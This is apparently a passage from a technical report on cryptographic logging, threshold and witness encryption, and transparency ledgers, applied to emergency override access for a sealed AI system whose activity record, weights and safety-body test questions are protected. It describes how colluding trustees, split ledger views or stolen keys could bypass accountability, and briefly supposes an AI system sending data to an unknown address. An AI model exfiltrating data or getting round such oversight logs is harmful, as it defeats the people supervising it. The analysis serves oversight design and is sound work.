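SafetyPin spreads each backup key across 40 HSMs from a pool of thousands. The phone chooses them by hashing the PIN with the username and other public data. It splits the key into 40 Shamir shares, any 20 of which can reconstruct it, and encrypts one share for each chosen HSM. The ciphertexts do not reveal which HSMs can decrypt them, so an attacker who does not know the PIN cannot tell which HSMs to steal.

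Recovery follows these steps:

1. The phone asks the backup provider to log the attempt. The entry contains the username and a hash that fixes the choice of HSMs and the backup without revealing them.
2. The provider collects a batch of attempts, about every ten minutes, and adds them to the log. The HSMs audit the update and adopt the new root hash.
3. The provider gives the phone an inclusion proof, which the phone sends to its 40 HSMs along with the data behind the hash.
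4. Each HSM checks the proof, decrypts its share, confirms that the username matches, and returns the share. It then alters its own key so that it can never decrypt that backup again.

The last step makes SafetyPin stricter than Ryan's protocol, in which an old log entry allows the same decryption again. Because of this step, even someone who compromises every HSM after the recovery cannot open the backup. A lost reply could then lock out the rightful owner, so SafetyPin stores encrypted copies of the HSMs' replies for a replacement phone to use.

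The log lets users see whether anyone has tried to recover their data, and it also limits PIN guesses. The HSMs accept only one or a small fixed number of log entries per username and refuse any attempt that is not logged, so an attacker cannot work through a million possible PINs. The developer and the safety body could apply a similar limit to override requests, for example by having the trustees refuse a third override in the same month. However, this could also block access in a real third emergency.

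SafetyPin also addresses the problem of trustees following different branches. Each HSM is too slow to check every addition to the log, so the provider divides each update into as many pieces as there are HSMs, and each HSM checks about 128 pieces chosen at random. An HSM adopts the new root hash only after every online HSM has signed it, so the honest ones should all hold the same hash. If *f* is the fraction of compromised HSMs and each HSM checks *C* pieces, the chance that no honest HSM checks a particular piece is at most e^(−(1 − 2*f*)*C*). With *f* = 1/16 and *C* = 128, this bound is e^−112, which is effectively zero.

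Agreement among the HSMs doesn't guarantee that anyone outside can read the log. Dauterman and colleagues' design allows anyone to audit it, and they suggest letting users name outside auditors whose signatures the HSMs would require. But they accept that some providers may show the log only to selected organisations, or to nobody. The limit on PIN guesses would still work in that case, but users might never learn of an attempt. The provider can also reset the number of guesses by starting a new, empty log, though each HSM permits only a fixed number of resets. If the log were used for override records, someone would have to preserve the old logs.

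With the chosen settings, backups stay secret if attackers compromise up to 1/16 of the HSMs, or about 194 in a pool of 3,100. Users can still recover their data if up to 1/64 of the HSMs fail, or about 48. The secrecy guarantee does not cover an attacker who compromises the relevant HSMs during a recovery. It also requires at least a few hundred HSMs to hide the chosen 40 among. The five trustees in the scenario could not get the same protection, because everyone would know who they were.

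Dauterman and colleagues built a prototype with 100 SoloKeys, small security devices that cost $20 each. Recovery using 40 of them took 1.01 seconds, excluding the wait for the next log update, which would average several minutes. That wait would matter far more than the recovery time to engineers watching a system send data to an unknown address. A log for rare overrides could probably update on request, since it would have no large batches to process.

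The SafetyPin paper estimates that handling a billion recoveries a year would take about 3,100 SoloKeys, and that the system needs 50 to 100 times as many HSMs as standard backup systems. The SoloKeys would cost about $61,000, but they don't resist attacks that measure a chip's timing or power use. A pool of 800 high-end HSMs, which could tolerate 50 compromised ones, would cost $14.8 million, or about 2.5% of the estimated $600 million a year for storing the backups. Checking a log before releasing a key share therefore adds only a modest expense, at least at this scale.

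### Trustees who collude

Three of the five trustees in the scenario could decrypt the test questions without using the log, because the logging check is part of the trustees' software and nothing in the ciphertext enforces it. They could run altered software that skips the check, combine their results and sign whatever root hash the safety body expected.

Trustees who conspire to decrypt a file without logging it could use secure multiparty computation to avoid leaving evidence with one another. Ordinarily, a trustee that sends an accomplice its part of the decryption gives that accomplice something to reveal later. Secure multiparty computation is a family of methods for calculating a joint result without revealing anyone's private input, so the trustees could combine their shares and obtain the decrypted file without seeing one another's contributions. *Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold)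 Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs* (Chiang, David, Frederiksen et al., 2024) raises this objection to threshold encryption.

One proposed type of encryption forces the parties who decrypt a ciphertext to produce a self-incriminating proof, which is evidence that they decrypted it. This proof is stronger evidence than a log entry, which shows only that someone had permission to decrypt.

A party that holds the whole key can decrypt the file and destroy the proof, so producing a proof is not enough. For this case, Chiang and colleagues add the stricter requirement that if decryption succeeds, the proof must have been published. They suggest using it to hold a trusted execution environment accountable. Meeting the requirement takes a public record that the key holder cannot forge and a form of encryption, such as witness encryption, that can make decryption depend on that record.

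The guarantee is weaker with several trustees. At least one trustee who takes part in a decryption learns a self-incriminating proof, even if the trustees use secure multiparty computation, but nothing forces that trustee to publish it. The trustee could still leak the proof at any time, which should deter a commercial key-custody firm whose business would suffer if customers learned of a secret decryption.

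This result relies on an assumption called multiparty computation (MPC) hardness, from *Individual Cryptography* (2023) by Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej. The assumption is that some calculations are quick for one machine that has all the data but very slow for several machines that must keep their data hidden from one another. Computing an enormous number of hashes is an example, because the machines would have to compute each hash jointly. If decryption requires such a calculation, the conspirators cannot finish it in a reasonable time unless one of them holds all the necessary data, including the proof.

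The assumption is therefore about speed. It would be weaker if joint computation became faster or if the conspirators could wait. An engineer responding to an emergency cannot wait long, but someone who wants to read the safety body's test questions before next year's evaluation may have months. Honest trustees would also have to do the extra calculation during a real emergency, so the designers could not make it arbitrarily long.

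The deterrent also depends on who the trustees are. If the developer secretly controlled three of them, one of the three would still learn the proof but would have no reason to leak it. The university, the charity and the custody firm have separate reputations to protect, and any of them that joined a conspiracy would have to trust the other conspirators to keep the proof secret indefinitely.

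## Encryption that opens only after publication: law-enforcement access systems

Colluding trustees can skip the logging check because it exists only in their software. An alternative is to build the check into the ciphertext, so that nobody can decrypt it without evidence that a request is public. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) investigated whether this could work for police access to encrypted messages.

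Most proposals for police access use key escrow, in which an authority keeps keys that can decrypt users' messages. Green and colleagues identify three weaknesses. The keys can decrypt most of the system's traffic, so they must be protected from hostile states yet remain available for everyday requests. Anyone who steals a copy can decrypt messages without leaving a trace. The system also relies on a human operator to connect the legal process to the technical one, and operators have abused surveillance systems before.

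Green and colleagues want a system that resists abuse, which they distinguish from one that is impossible to abuse. The police could still misuse an abuse-resistant system, but others would quickly detect the misuse and could replace the keys.

### Warrants and the public ledger

In this design, users exchange messages, law enforcement requests warrants and reads the messages that approved warrants cover, and a judge approves or rejects each request. All three can read a public append-only ledger. The ledger holds no decryption secrets, so an attacker who took it over would not gain any keys.

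A warrant, *w*, has no effect until the police activate it by publishing information about it on the ledger. Three functions, fixed when the system is set up, control what a warrant can do:

- The policy function, p(*w*), returns 1 if the system allows the warrant. It might reject any warrant with more than a hundred targets.
- The transparency function, t(*w*), selects what the public learns about the warrant, such as the number of targets but not their names.
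- The scope function, θ(*w*, *meta*), returns 1 if the warrant covers a message with the metadata *meta*, such as its sender and date.

A fourth function checks that a message's metadata is accurate.

In the joint-control scenario, the developer's engineers would take the place of the police, and *w* would be their override request. Someone would also have to act as the judge. If the safety body did, the engineers could not get access while its staff were asleep, so the two parties would probably need an on-call third party for that role. This design requires both publication and approval, whereas Ryan's device requires only a log entry.

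### Prospective access

Prospective access lets the police open only messages that users encrypt after a warrant becomes active, much like a traditional wiretap. It works as follows:

1. The police encrypt all their active warrants together and post the result on the ledger, along with t(*w*) for each warrant. They add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. This one shows that the judge signed every warrant and that every warrant satisfies p.
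2. Before sending a message, the sender's app fetches the latest post and checks the proof.
3. The app encrypts the message twice. The recipient can open the first ciphertext with an ordinary key. The app builds the second from the latest post, and it gives the police the message only if θ returns 1 for at least one active warrant.
4. The app attaches a proof that both ciphertexts contain the same message. The recipient, or in practice the service provider, rejects messages that fail this check.

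The second ciphertext uses non-interactive secure computation, which lets two parties compute a joint result from their private inputs by sending one message each. The police contribute the warrants, and the sender contributes the message and its metadata. The sender never learns whether a warrant applies. Green and colleagues acknowledge that the general version is very inefficient, although a faster one is possible if every warrant names specific people.

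A warrant activated on Tuesday cannot open Monday's messages because they were encrypted using a ledger post that did not include the warrant, so there is no master key to steal. The main practical drawback is that every user's app needs regular access to the ledger.

### Retrospective access

The police often want messages from before an investigation began, for example after a terrorist attack. Providing this retrospective access is harder because nobody knows at the time of encryption which warrants a judge will later sign. Green and colleagues combine a proof-of-publication ledger with extractable witness encryption to provide it.

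A proof-of-publication ledger gives whoever posts an entry a proof that the entry is public. Anyone can check this proof, and it can't be forged for an entry that was never posted. The proof must show that the entry is on the ledger everyone reads, which an inclusion proof alone does not do. Unlike Ryan's device, a ciphertext does not store an earlier root hash, so the police could open it with an inclusion proof from a log they had created in private.

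Green and colleagues point to blockchains, maintained by many independent participants, as evidence that such ledgers can operate safely at scale. Split views remain a danger. In *Deflating Mass-Surveillance Attempts in the Post-Snowden Era*, Bruschi, Esposito and colleagues list "secret forking" among the threats to such schemes, in which an attacker would build a private branch of the blockchain containing the required entry and use it to decrypt.

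Witness encryption encrypts data to a condition instead of a key. The condition is a test that a computer can run quickly, and a witness is any input that passes. For example, someone could encrypt a message to an unsolved puzzle so that whoever solved the puzzle could read it. In the retrospective design, the witness for a message is a signed warrant, *w*, together with a ledger entry and its proof of publication. It passes the test if:

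- the proof of publication is valid
- the entry contains t(*w*)
- the judge's signature on the warrant is valid
- p(*w*) = 1
- θ(*w*, *meta*) = 1

Following the rules gives the police everything they need to decrypt the message, so no device or trustee has to check that they followed them.

Ordinary witness encryption guarantees secrecy only if no witness exists. That is not enough here, because a valid signature and a valid proof of publication always exist as strings, even if nobody has produced them. Extractable witness encryption gives the stronger guarantee that anyone who can learn something about the message must already have a witness, in the sense that another program could extract it from the program they use.

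### Progress towards a practical construction

In 2021, Green and colleagues thought that extractable witness encryption for general conditions was unlikely to exist, citing a 2014 result by Garg, Gentry, Halevi and Wichs. Stambler (2025), in *Achieving Blockchain-Secured Cryptographic Primitives from Signature-Based Witness Encryption*, reported that nobody knew how to construct it in the standard model, where security proofs do not replace parts of the system with idealised versions. The known alternatives were highly inefficient. Soukhanov, Rebenko and colleagues (2026), in *Implementable Witness Encryption from Arithmetic Affine Determinant Programs*, still called practical efficiency for general conditions a challenge.

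A practical construction may now exist. In the preprint *Praxis*, Tse, Vanjani and Vesely (2026) present what they call the first practical scheme. It encrypts to the checking procedure for Groth16, a very short type of zero-knowledge proof. Because that procedure can check a proof about any program, the scheme needs the same resources for every condition. To decrypt, a person with a witness produces a Groth16 proof and then finds one secret integer, which takes about 700 million comparisons on average. A person without a witness would have to guess four such integers at once or solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe is hard.

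At a security level where an attack would take about 2^100 operations, the ciphertext is 7.88 GiB. Encryption takes seconds on a laptop and needs about 12 GB of memory. The closest earlier construction, published by Hair and Sahai the same year, would need more than 100 billion GiB for the same task.

A messaging service could hardly attach a 7.88 GiB ciphertext to every message. But the scheme encrypts a key, which can then protect a file of any size, so the overhead might be acceptable for a set of test questions or the weights of a large model. It would be a burden for the activity record, because changing keys every hour would produce about 189 GiB of ciphertexts a day.

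The security proof treats the underlying algebra and hash functions as ideal, so the gap that Stambler described remains open. Tse and colleagues provide computer-checked proofs of their main theorems, but those proofs make the same assumption.

The scheme also depends on an honest Groth16 setup. Anyone who kept the secret random numbers from the setup could decrypt every ciphertext made with it without leaving a record on any ledger, so they would in effect hold an escrow key. The developer and the safety body would need to generate the setup jointly, so that neither learned the secret numbers.

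### The lower bound

Green and colleagues also asked whether another retrospective design could avoid extractable witness encryption. They proved that any protocol meeting their definition of retrospective access can be turned into an extractable witness encryption scheme for a particular language (a family of conditions). That language depends on the protocol's ledger, policy and approval process. Its witnesses are records of a complete run, in which a user sends a message with the given metadata, the judge approves a warrant, the police activate it, and the system confirms that the warrant covers the message.

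The proof uses the access system as the encryption scheme. A message is encrypted by sending it through the system and decrypted by running the system's access procedure with the witness. Suppose the police and the judge collude and learn something about the message. If they requested and activated a warrant that covers it, another program can extract a witness from their records. If they did not, they have broken the access system, because its definition requires that their records reveal nothing about a message that no active warrant covers. So if the access system is secure, the encryption scheme is too.

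Green and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that every retrospective system needs extractable witness encryption for *general* conditions. A system's conditions might be simple enough for existing encryption methods, particularly if it used a simple, centralised ledger, but anyone who compromised the central authority could then bypass the accountability rules. They concluded that a retrospective system with meaningful security was impractical with the techniques known at the time. *Praxis* may change that conclusion about practicality, but it does not affect the theorem.

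### Data encrypted before an emergency

None of this work concerns AI, but the distinction between the two kinds of access applies to the scenario. The model's weights, the test questions and the activity record up to that night were encrypted before anyone knew there would be an emergency, so opening them is retrospective access, which is the harder kind.

Prospective access would help only with new activity. The sealed system could check the ledger before encrypting each new part of its record and, if it found an active override, encrypt that part for the engineers as well. The engineers could then see what the system sent next, but not what led it to contact the unknown address. The override would not give them access to the weights either. Something would have to decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the engineers, and anything able to do that already has access to the weights.

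The safety body might prefer this narrower power because it would not give access to the body's test questions, but the engineers might find that it excludes the evidence they most need.

If the parties chose retrospective access, they would also have to consider who else could use the witness. In Bruschi and colleagues' design, the police request appears on a blockchain, and anyone who has the resulting witness can remove the outer layer of encryption. The design therefore adds an inner layer that only the authority's private key can open. Without such a layer, an override for the model's weights could let anyone who had stolen and kept a copy of the ciphertext decrypt them. Green and colleagues instead publish only t(*w*), so the public never sees the signed warrant that completes the witness.

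The condition for opening a ciphertext is also fixed when the data is encrypted. If someone stole the approver's signing key, the parties could issue a new key for future data, but the thief could still approve requests to open existing copies. The thief would have to publish each request, so the safety body would know about the access but could not stop it.

### Rotating committees instead of witness encryption

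*Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance* (Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues, 2023) proposes a retrospective system that replaces witness encryption with threshold encryption. In its example, the police can identify the sender of an anonymous message, though the same approach could reveal the message.

Each month, or at some other interval, a user and the system's operator jointly create a random secret that could identify the user's messages from that period. They split it into two parts, both of which are necessary to recover it. The operator keeps one part. The user encrypts the other with a committee's public key and gives the operator the ciphertext. The system then handles a request as follows:

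1. The police obtain a signed warrant from the judge, and the operator's part of the secret and the ciphertext from the operator.
2. They post a request on a blockchain. It includes some public information, a copy of the warrant encrypted for an auditor, and a zero-knowledge proof that the judge signed the warrant. They also re-encrypt the ciphertext so that the user cannot recognise it.
3. The committee members check the proof and return their parts of the decryption, which the police combine.
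4. The police join the two parts of the secret and use it to identify the user's messages.

The committee changes regularly. Its members come from the computers that run the blockchain, and nobody else knows who they are until they have sent their messages. Before sending them, each member divides its share of the decryption key among the next committee and deletes its own copy, so an attacker who then identifies the member can't steal the share from it.

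The public information can also help detect stolen keys. If it names the court that signed each warrant, a court that sees more warrants under its name on the blockchain than it has signed knows that someone else is using its key. An independent approver of AI overrides could make the same comparison.

This design again requires trust in several parties. Fetzer and colleagues assume that the judge and the auditor are honest, and the auditor can read every warrant. The operator has to cooperate, and it can leave out data about users who are colluding with it. The decryption protocol also assumes that attackers control only a limited fraction of the blockchain's computers.

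A dishonest committee majority cannot recover a secret alone, and neither can the operator and the police working together. But an operator working with a dishonest committee majority would have both parts and could recover the secret without posting a request. Fetzer and colleagues can avoid extractable witness encryption because they rely on a committee that holds a key.

The design is also poorly suited to emergencies. The committee handles requests only when it hands over to the next committee, so with daily handovers the engineers could wait up to a day. Fetzer and colleagues optimistically estimate that each ciphertext in their example would take at least 1.5 MiB without the required proofs, and they call this size unacceptable in practice. The committee's workload is more manageable because it grows with the number of users under surveillance, not the total number of users.

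### The dispute over accountable backdoors

Many security experts object to any system that gives the police special access to encrypted data, however carefully it records their requests. Bruschi and colleagues summarise the case against escrow and similar backdoors, which either concentrate risk in one place or add hidden ways in that attackers can exploit. A system run by trustworthy people today can still be insecure, because insiders may abuse it, keys may leak and governments may change. Bruschi and colleagues nevertheless favour research into access that depends on public conditions.

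The benefit to the police may also be limited. Green and colleagues note that determined criminals can encrypt a message themselves before sending it through the app, so the police would recover only another ciphertext. They add that secure retrospective systems are difficult to build, which may mean that such systems are inherently open to abuse. They take no position on whether governments should require access, and they stress that they are not proposing a system for deployment.

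Kleppmann (2021), in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, argues for compromise, fearing that governments will impose something worse if security experts refuse to discuss targeted surveillance at all. The police already use undisclosed software flaws to break into phones. They also seek to add hidden participants to private conversations, and neither method produces a public record.

His alternative is a form of log-before-act that uses the suspect's own phone. The messaging company adds each warrant it accepts to a public transparency log. The entry shows the jurisdiction, the type of crime and the dates, and includes a cryptographic commitment that fixes a single device as the target without revealing which one. The company then sends the phone an inclusion proof. If the phone's software finds that the entry is valid and refers to that phone, it silently uploads the requested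 data until the warrant expires. An oversight board sees every warrant and its target, and has legal powers to stop abuse.

This design needs neither a master key nor witness encryption because the phone can already read the messages stored on it. Because it relies on the phone, it cannot recover deleted messages or work while the phone is offline. The company can add fake log entries to hide the number of warrants, but it cannot report fewer than it uses. That guarantee holds only if the phone and the public see the same log and the company does not issue an update that removes the check.

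Kleppmann's argument is strongest if accountable access would replace the secret methods. His design does not prevent the police from continuing to use those methods, and if they did, the public log would show only part of the surveillance.

The developer and the safety body would have agreed to emergency access in advance, so objections about imposing it on unwilling users mostly do not apply, but an override still risks creating a new way to reach the sealed material. If the developer already keeps another copy of the model's weights, an override that opens the sealed copy may add little danger. Including the test questions would add more, because the developer has no other way to read them and logging the access could not make them secret again. The safety body would therefore have good reason to keep them outside the override.

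## Publishing keys, software and release rules before a key is released

The designs described so far record a request for access, such as a decryption or a warrant. Several systems that companies have built instead record a person's public key, the software that a service runs, or the rule that decides which machines receive a key. A single entry may therefore govern millions of decryptions. Two of these systems process data for AI services, so they are the existing systems most similar to the sealed system in the scenario.

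### Public keys

In an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, the sender's phone encrypts each message with the recipient's public key, which it gets from the service provider. If Bob asks for Alice's key and the provider sends him a key of its own, the provider can read his message, encrypt it again with Alice's real key and pass it on without either of them noticing.

Key transparency makes the provider commit publicly to the keys it gives out. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a provider that keeps a directory of bindings between usernames and public keys. At regular intervals, about once an hour in the paper's evaluation, the provider arranges the bindings in a Merkle tree and signs the root hash together with a hash of the previous signed root. When Bob's phone asks for Alice's key, the provider has to send an inclusion proof that connects her binding to the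 latest signed root.

The proof shows that the key is in the directory, but someone still has to check that it is the right one. Alice's own phone can do this because it generated the key. It looks up her entry in every new version of the directory and warns her about any change she didn't make. By default, the provider can replace a key without a signature from the old one, because people lose their phones. Cautious users can require that signature, but then they can't recover their username if they lose the key.

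Each username has one possible position in the tree, so Alice's phone needs one short proof to check her entry. In a certificate log, where entries can be anywhere, the owner of a website has to search the whole log or pay someone to do it. Fixed positions also allow a proof of absence, which shows that a username has no entry. If an override log gave each ciphertext its own position, the log keeper could prove to the safety body that nobody had requested the test questions, and the safety body wouldn't have to read the other entries. The log would also have to forbid removals. CONIKS directories allow entries to change, so a phone that has been offline has to check every version it missed, in case a false key appeared and disappeared between two checks.

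The provider could still create a split view by showing Alice a directory with her real key and Bob one with the false key. CONIKS relies on auditors to expose this. Other providers act as auditors, and anyone else can too. An auditor stores the latest root that a provider has signed, which takes less than 1 kB, and checks that each new root contains the hash of the previous one. Alice's phone picks one or more auditors at random, fetches the latest root each has received from her provider, and compares it with its own.

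As with Ryan's log, a provider that has split its directory can never merge the two versions, because each signed root commits to all the earlier ones. Two different roots signed for the same hour are evidence that anyone can verify. The auditors therefore act as witnesses, although they pass on the provider's signed root without adding their own signature. Melara and colleagues put the daily download at about 17.6 kB for monitoring one's own key and 2.5 kB for auditing each provider. They assume that the provider cannot block all of a user's communications, because a phone that discovers a split must be able to report it.

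*Parakeet* (2023), a later design for production-scale messaging services, also separates the directory of keys from the channel through which users get short commitments to it. WhatsApp launched a key-transparency directory in 2023.

These systems reveal substituted keys but not uses of a private key. If a thief copies Alice's private key from her phone and reads her messages, her entry in the directory stays the same and every proof remains valid. *Key Transparency offers tamper-evident key discovery*, from transparency.dev, mentions a proposal by two British officials to add "ghost keys" to conversations without notifying users. Monitoring could detect a ghost key that the provider added to Alice's entry, but not an agency that had obtained the key she already uses.

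A public log of the device's encryption key, *ek*, would help the safety body in the scenario only when it encrypts its test questions. The log would help it confirm that it was using the same key as everyone else, and not one that the developer had made for it. The log would not record which nights someone used the matching private key.

### Software

Remote attestation identifies the software running on a machine but doesn't show that the software is trustworthy. In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (2023), Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues argued that users can't solve this by reviewing the code. Reviewers miss critical flaws for years, cloud services often change every week, and an urgent security patch can't wait until every user has read it. They propose code transparency, in which users accept only software that its makers have already recorded publicly, so that auditors can examine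 it later.

Their example is an AI service with which people discuss their health, finances and politics. An update to the service goes through these steps:

1. The service provider signs a claim that contains the hash of the new program.
2. A transparency service checks the claim against its registration policy, adds it to a public ledger and returns a receipt, which consists of an inclusion proof and a signed root hash.
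3. The cloud company starts a TEE that loads the program, and the hardware attests to the program's hash.
4. The user's software checks that the attested hash matches the claim and that the receipt is valid. Only then does it send the conversation.

This is log-before-act, where the privileged act is running new software. Suppose a government orders the provider to eavesdrop on one customer. The provider could send that customer's requests to an altered program that forwards every message to a third party, and sign it as a security update. The customer would see normal replies and a valid attestation. But if the customer's software requires a receipt, the altered program must appear in the ledger that everyone shares, signed by whoever approved it.

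An auditor still has to find any problem in the published material. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect only a limited number of organisations to carry out audits, because the work takes substantial resources. They want some checks to happen in advance under the registration policy, for example by refusing software unless its makers have deposited the source files somewhere outside their control.

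A receipt also stays valid after the software becomes unsafe. A cloud company could run last year's version, with a flaw that attackers know how to exploit, and show a valid receipt for it. Claims can therefore carry an expiry date, or the transparency service can issue fresh receipts proving that no newer claim has replaced the old one. If the company has to attach a new receipt every day, the software will be at most a day out of date.

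### Signing Transparency and its outside assessment

Microsoft has built a service of this kind, called Signing Transparency. According to Microsoft, it is generally available, but outsiders can use it to verify only four services: Azure Attestation, a hardware-backed key store, Azure confidential ledger and Signing Transparency itself. None of these runs AI models, although Azure Attestation checks machines and the key store protects keys for services that may.

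Microsoft describes the aim as "detection over prevention". Someone who steals a software-signing key can still sign a malicious program. The ledger is meant to expose the signature, but it can do so only if someone requires a receipt from the ledger. A thief can sign a program on a private computer without contacting the ledger, and a machine that checks only the signature will run it.

The registration policy runs inside a TEE together with the keys that sign receipts, so the operator can't quietly exempt one submission. Microsoft acknowledges two remaining risks. An attacker who compromises the TEE platform might produce diverging branches of the ledger. After a catastrophic failure, a malicious operator could also start a replacement network from an earlier part of the ledger, dropping the latest entries. Microsoft advises readers to keep their receipts and check that the replacement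 ledger still contains those entries. That would not be enough for an override log, because the developer's engineers would hold the receipt for their own request and have the least reason to produce it. The safety body would need to save its own copies of the entries, or at least of the signed root hashes.

IOActive's *Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) is an outside review that Microsoft commissioned. From 28 April to 13 June 2025, the security firm's consultants read the source code of the service and the framework beneath it, tested a copy that Microsoft had set up for the purpose, and sent it 100,000 deliberately corrupted messages. They reported four findings:

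- A copying mistake in the code that reads AMD's attestation reports filled two fields from the wrong variable. IOActive rated this a medium risk and confirmed that Microsoft had fixed it.
- A script downloaded a design-checking tool without verifying it cryptographically. The tool is not part of the production system.
- The scripting engine used for policies had a known flaw that let a script run operating-system commands. The consultants tried to reach the flaw through a policy script and failed, because Microsoft's build leaves out the relevant functions.
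- Public interfaces disclosed internal details such as network addresses, which would help only an attacker who was already inside.

IOActive called the system's security "robust", but its assessment did not cover the hardware, the process that first sets up the service, or claims that depend on how Microsoft runs the production version. Microsoft summarized the assessment more broadly, saying it confirmed that the service met its security commitments. The setup process matters because it supplies the first secrets, users and code. IOActive warns that an attacker who controlled both the hardware environment and the service at that stage could make malicious changes later. A safety body relying on such a ledger would therefore want to watch its creation, or receive evidence of it that someone else could check.

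### Azure confidential inferencing

A key service can use a ledger of approved software to decide who receives a key. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, a technical description from 2024, applies this to prompts sent to AI models, though it describes part of the design as planned. Russinovich, Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer, still lists the version for Whisper, a speech-recognition model, as a preview in slides from 2026 (*Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*).

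The process is as follows:

1. A key service that itself runs in protected hardware generates a key pair. It gives clients the public key, with evidence that ties the key to the current release policy.
2. The client checks the evidence and encrypts its prompt. The machines that route the prompt through Microsoft's network see only ciphertext.
3. A machine that needs the private key sends the key service an attestation of its software. It also has to present ledger receipts for its disk image and for its container policy, the list of programs it may run and how it may run them.
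4. If everything satisfies the release policy, the key service encrypts the private key so that only this machine can open it, and sends it.
5. The machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer. It keeps the private key for later prompts.

The third step denies a key to any machine running unregistered software. This check happens when a machine requests a key, not each time it opens a prompt. The machine makes another request only when it receives a prompt encrypted with a key it doesn't already hold. The log therefore grows when Microsoft changes the software or the policy, and may not grow at all on a day with ten million prompts.

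The container policy has the same property. Administrators normally direct cloud machines through a control system that can start programs and change settings, but here a hardened component inside the protected machine refuses any command outside the registered policy. Administrators can therefore open a debugging session only if the policy allows it, and a policy that did would let them open one every day under a single entry.

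The design lets Microsoft update the code at any time, provided that it registers the update first, so that it can fix a newly discovered flaw without waiting for users to approve the fix. This is the closest the design comes to a logged emergency power. The entry for an update identifies the new software and who signed it, but it can't show whose prompts that software will read. Microsoft also promises to record every change to the release policy in the ledger, but it doesn't say that it must record the change before making it.

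Some of the software is also closed to outside readers, so an auditor would know exactly which program ran but couldn't read its code. Microsoft says that certain OpenAI models use proprietary code, and that for these it may have to rely on limits to the program's network and disk access to show that data can't leak.

### Google's private analytics

Google's system, described in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, fixes the rule earlier, when a phone uploads encrypted data. The phone attaches an access policy that limits which programs can get the decryption keys. Before uploading anything, it checks two inclusion proofs, one for the key service's software and one for the policy. The log prevents Google from giving one person's phone a special policy that nobody else can see.

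In one production use, a Gemma language model sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic. The model runs inside a TEE and handles one upload at a time, and the system clears the model's working memory between uploads. Analysts receive only totals, to which the system adds random noise so that no single upload has much effect on the result, a technique called differential privacy. The access policy fixes both the program and the numerical privacy settings that determine how much the results can reveal.

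If Google registers a new program next month, the attached policy prevents that program from reading this month's uploads unless the policy already allows it. Logging software updates alone would not prevent this. Google can plan for some changes by listing several versions of a program in one policy, but the phone can check the whole list before it sends anything. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, Google could not use a program missing from that list to read the data.

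Google's system also keeps a record of use, though not a public one. The policy can, for example, limit each upload to use in one result. Programs inside the TEEs can start work without recording anything, but their output stays encrypted, and they can't get the key to the final result until the key service updates its record of what they have used. This is close to log-before-act, with the release of the result as the act. The record can be as brief as a note that all data from before a certain date has no permitted uses left. Such a record enforces the limit, but the published design doesn't let users look up each use of their upload.

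The system also doesn't yet protect against leaks through side channels, such as how long a program takes or the size of its encrypted files. It assumes that the chip's manufacturer does not collude with Google, since anyone who could forge an attestation could request the keys.

### One entry for a rule or one for each use

All of these systems log something before a key does its work, but they differ in how much can happen afterwards without another entry.

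| System | What an entry identifies | What needs no further entry |
|---|---|---|
| CONIKS | A username's public key | Any use of the private key |
| Signing Transparency | A software release | Any number of runs of that release |
| Azure confidential inferencing | A machine's software or a release policy | Opening every prompt encrypted with a released key |
| Google's private analytics | The key service's software or an access policy | Every result the policy allows |
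| Ryan's device | One ciphertext | Decrypting the same ciphertext again |

Suppose the developer and the safety body set up a key service like Azure's for their sealed system. In March they register a maintenance program for diagnosing faults, which decrypts and displays the file an engineer names. The safety body agrees to the registration after reading the source code and finding nothing hidden.

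On the night of the emergency, the engineers use the program to open the activity record. The key service checks the attestation and the receipt from March, finds both valid, and releases the key. A week later an engineer runs the same program on the test questions, and the attestation and receipt are still valid. By the end of the year someone may have run the program fifty times without breaking a rule or altering a record, and the log still contains only the one entry that the safety body approved.

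For every override to leave its own entry, the parties would have to change several things, all of which are inferred here from the designs above:

- The key service would have to demand an inclusion proof for an override record as well as a receipt for the program. The record would name the requester and contain the reason and a hash of the file.
- Each record would have to work only once. The key service could issue a random number for the requester to include, and refuse to accept the same number twice. It would then need a reliable memory of the numbers it had accepted.
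- Each file, and each short period of the activity record, would need its own key, as with Ryan's device, and the program would have to delete the key after use.
- The key service would have to store, check and sign root hashes as Ryan's device does, so that the safety body could detect a split view.
- No single party could be allowed to change the release policy. If the developer could register a new policy without these conditions, that one entry would permit unlimited unlogged overrides from then on. The safety body might notice it the next morning, after the engineers had opened everything.

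Because of the last condition, the parties would still need to log the rules. An override record is useful only if the key service refuses requests without one, and the safety body learns this from the registered software and policy.

Logging each use is more demanding. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' prototype can register 1,550 claims a second, or about 134 million a day, whereas Google designed its system for billions of uploads a day. One log entry could cover a large batch of uses, but frequent public entries might still reveal when people were using a service. Overrides should be rare enough that neither problem matters. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), mentioned earlier, describes a confidential service that records each disclosure.

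A single entry can be enough when the approved program reveals little however often someone runs it. Google's limits on noise and repeated use are meant to have that effect. The developer and the safety body could do something similar by registering a narrow diagnostic tool that lists the addresses the AI system has contacted and how much data it has sent to each. The safety body might not mind how often the engineers ran this tool, and they could use it to answer their first question on the night of the emergency. They would need an override only to read what the system had sent.

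### Having no emergency access

Another option is to give nobody the power to override. Microsoft's confidential inferencing comes close to this for prompts, which Microsoft says the service does not store, log or use for debugging. Once the service has returned its answer, there should be no saved prompt for an emergency key to decrypt.

Apple's 2024 security description of Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run AI requests too large for customers' devices, explicitly requires that the system's design allow no privileged runtime access. Staff should have no interface for bypassing the privacy protections, even to deal with a serious outage.

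The choice suits a service that can discard its data and restart a faulty machine. It suits the scenario less well because the developer and the safety body keep the activity record so that someone can examine it when the AI system behaves strangely. Without an override, the engineers could switch the system off that night, but they would have to wait for the safety body before finding out what it had sent.

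An operator that has removed emergency access can put it back in the next software update. Users are protected only if their devices refuse software that is not in a public log and someone reads the new version closely enough to notice the restored access.

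## Declaring a disclosure before it leaves a confidential AI service: CORDE

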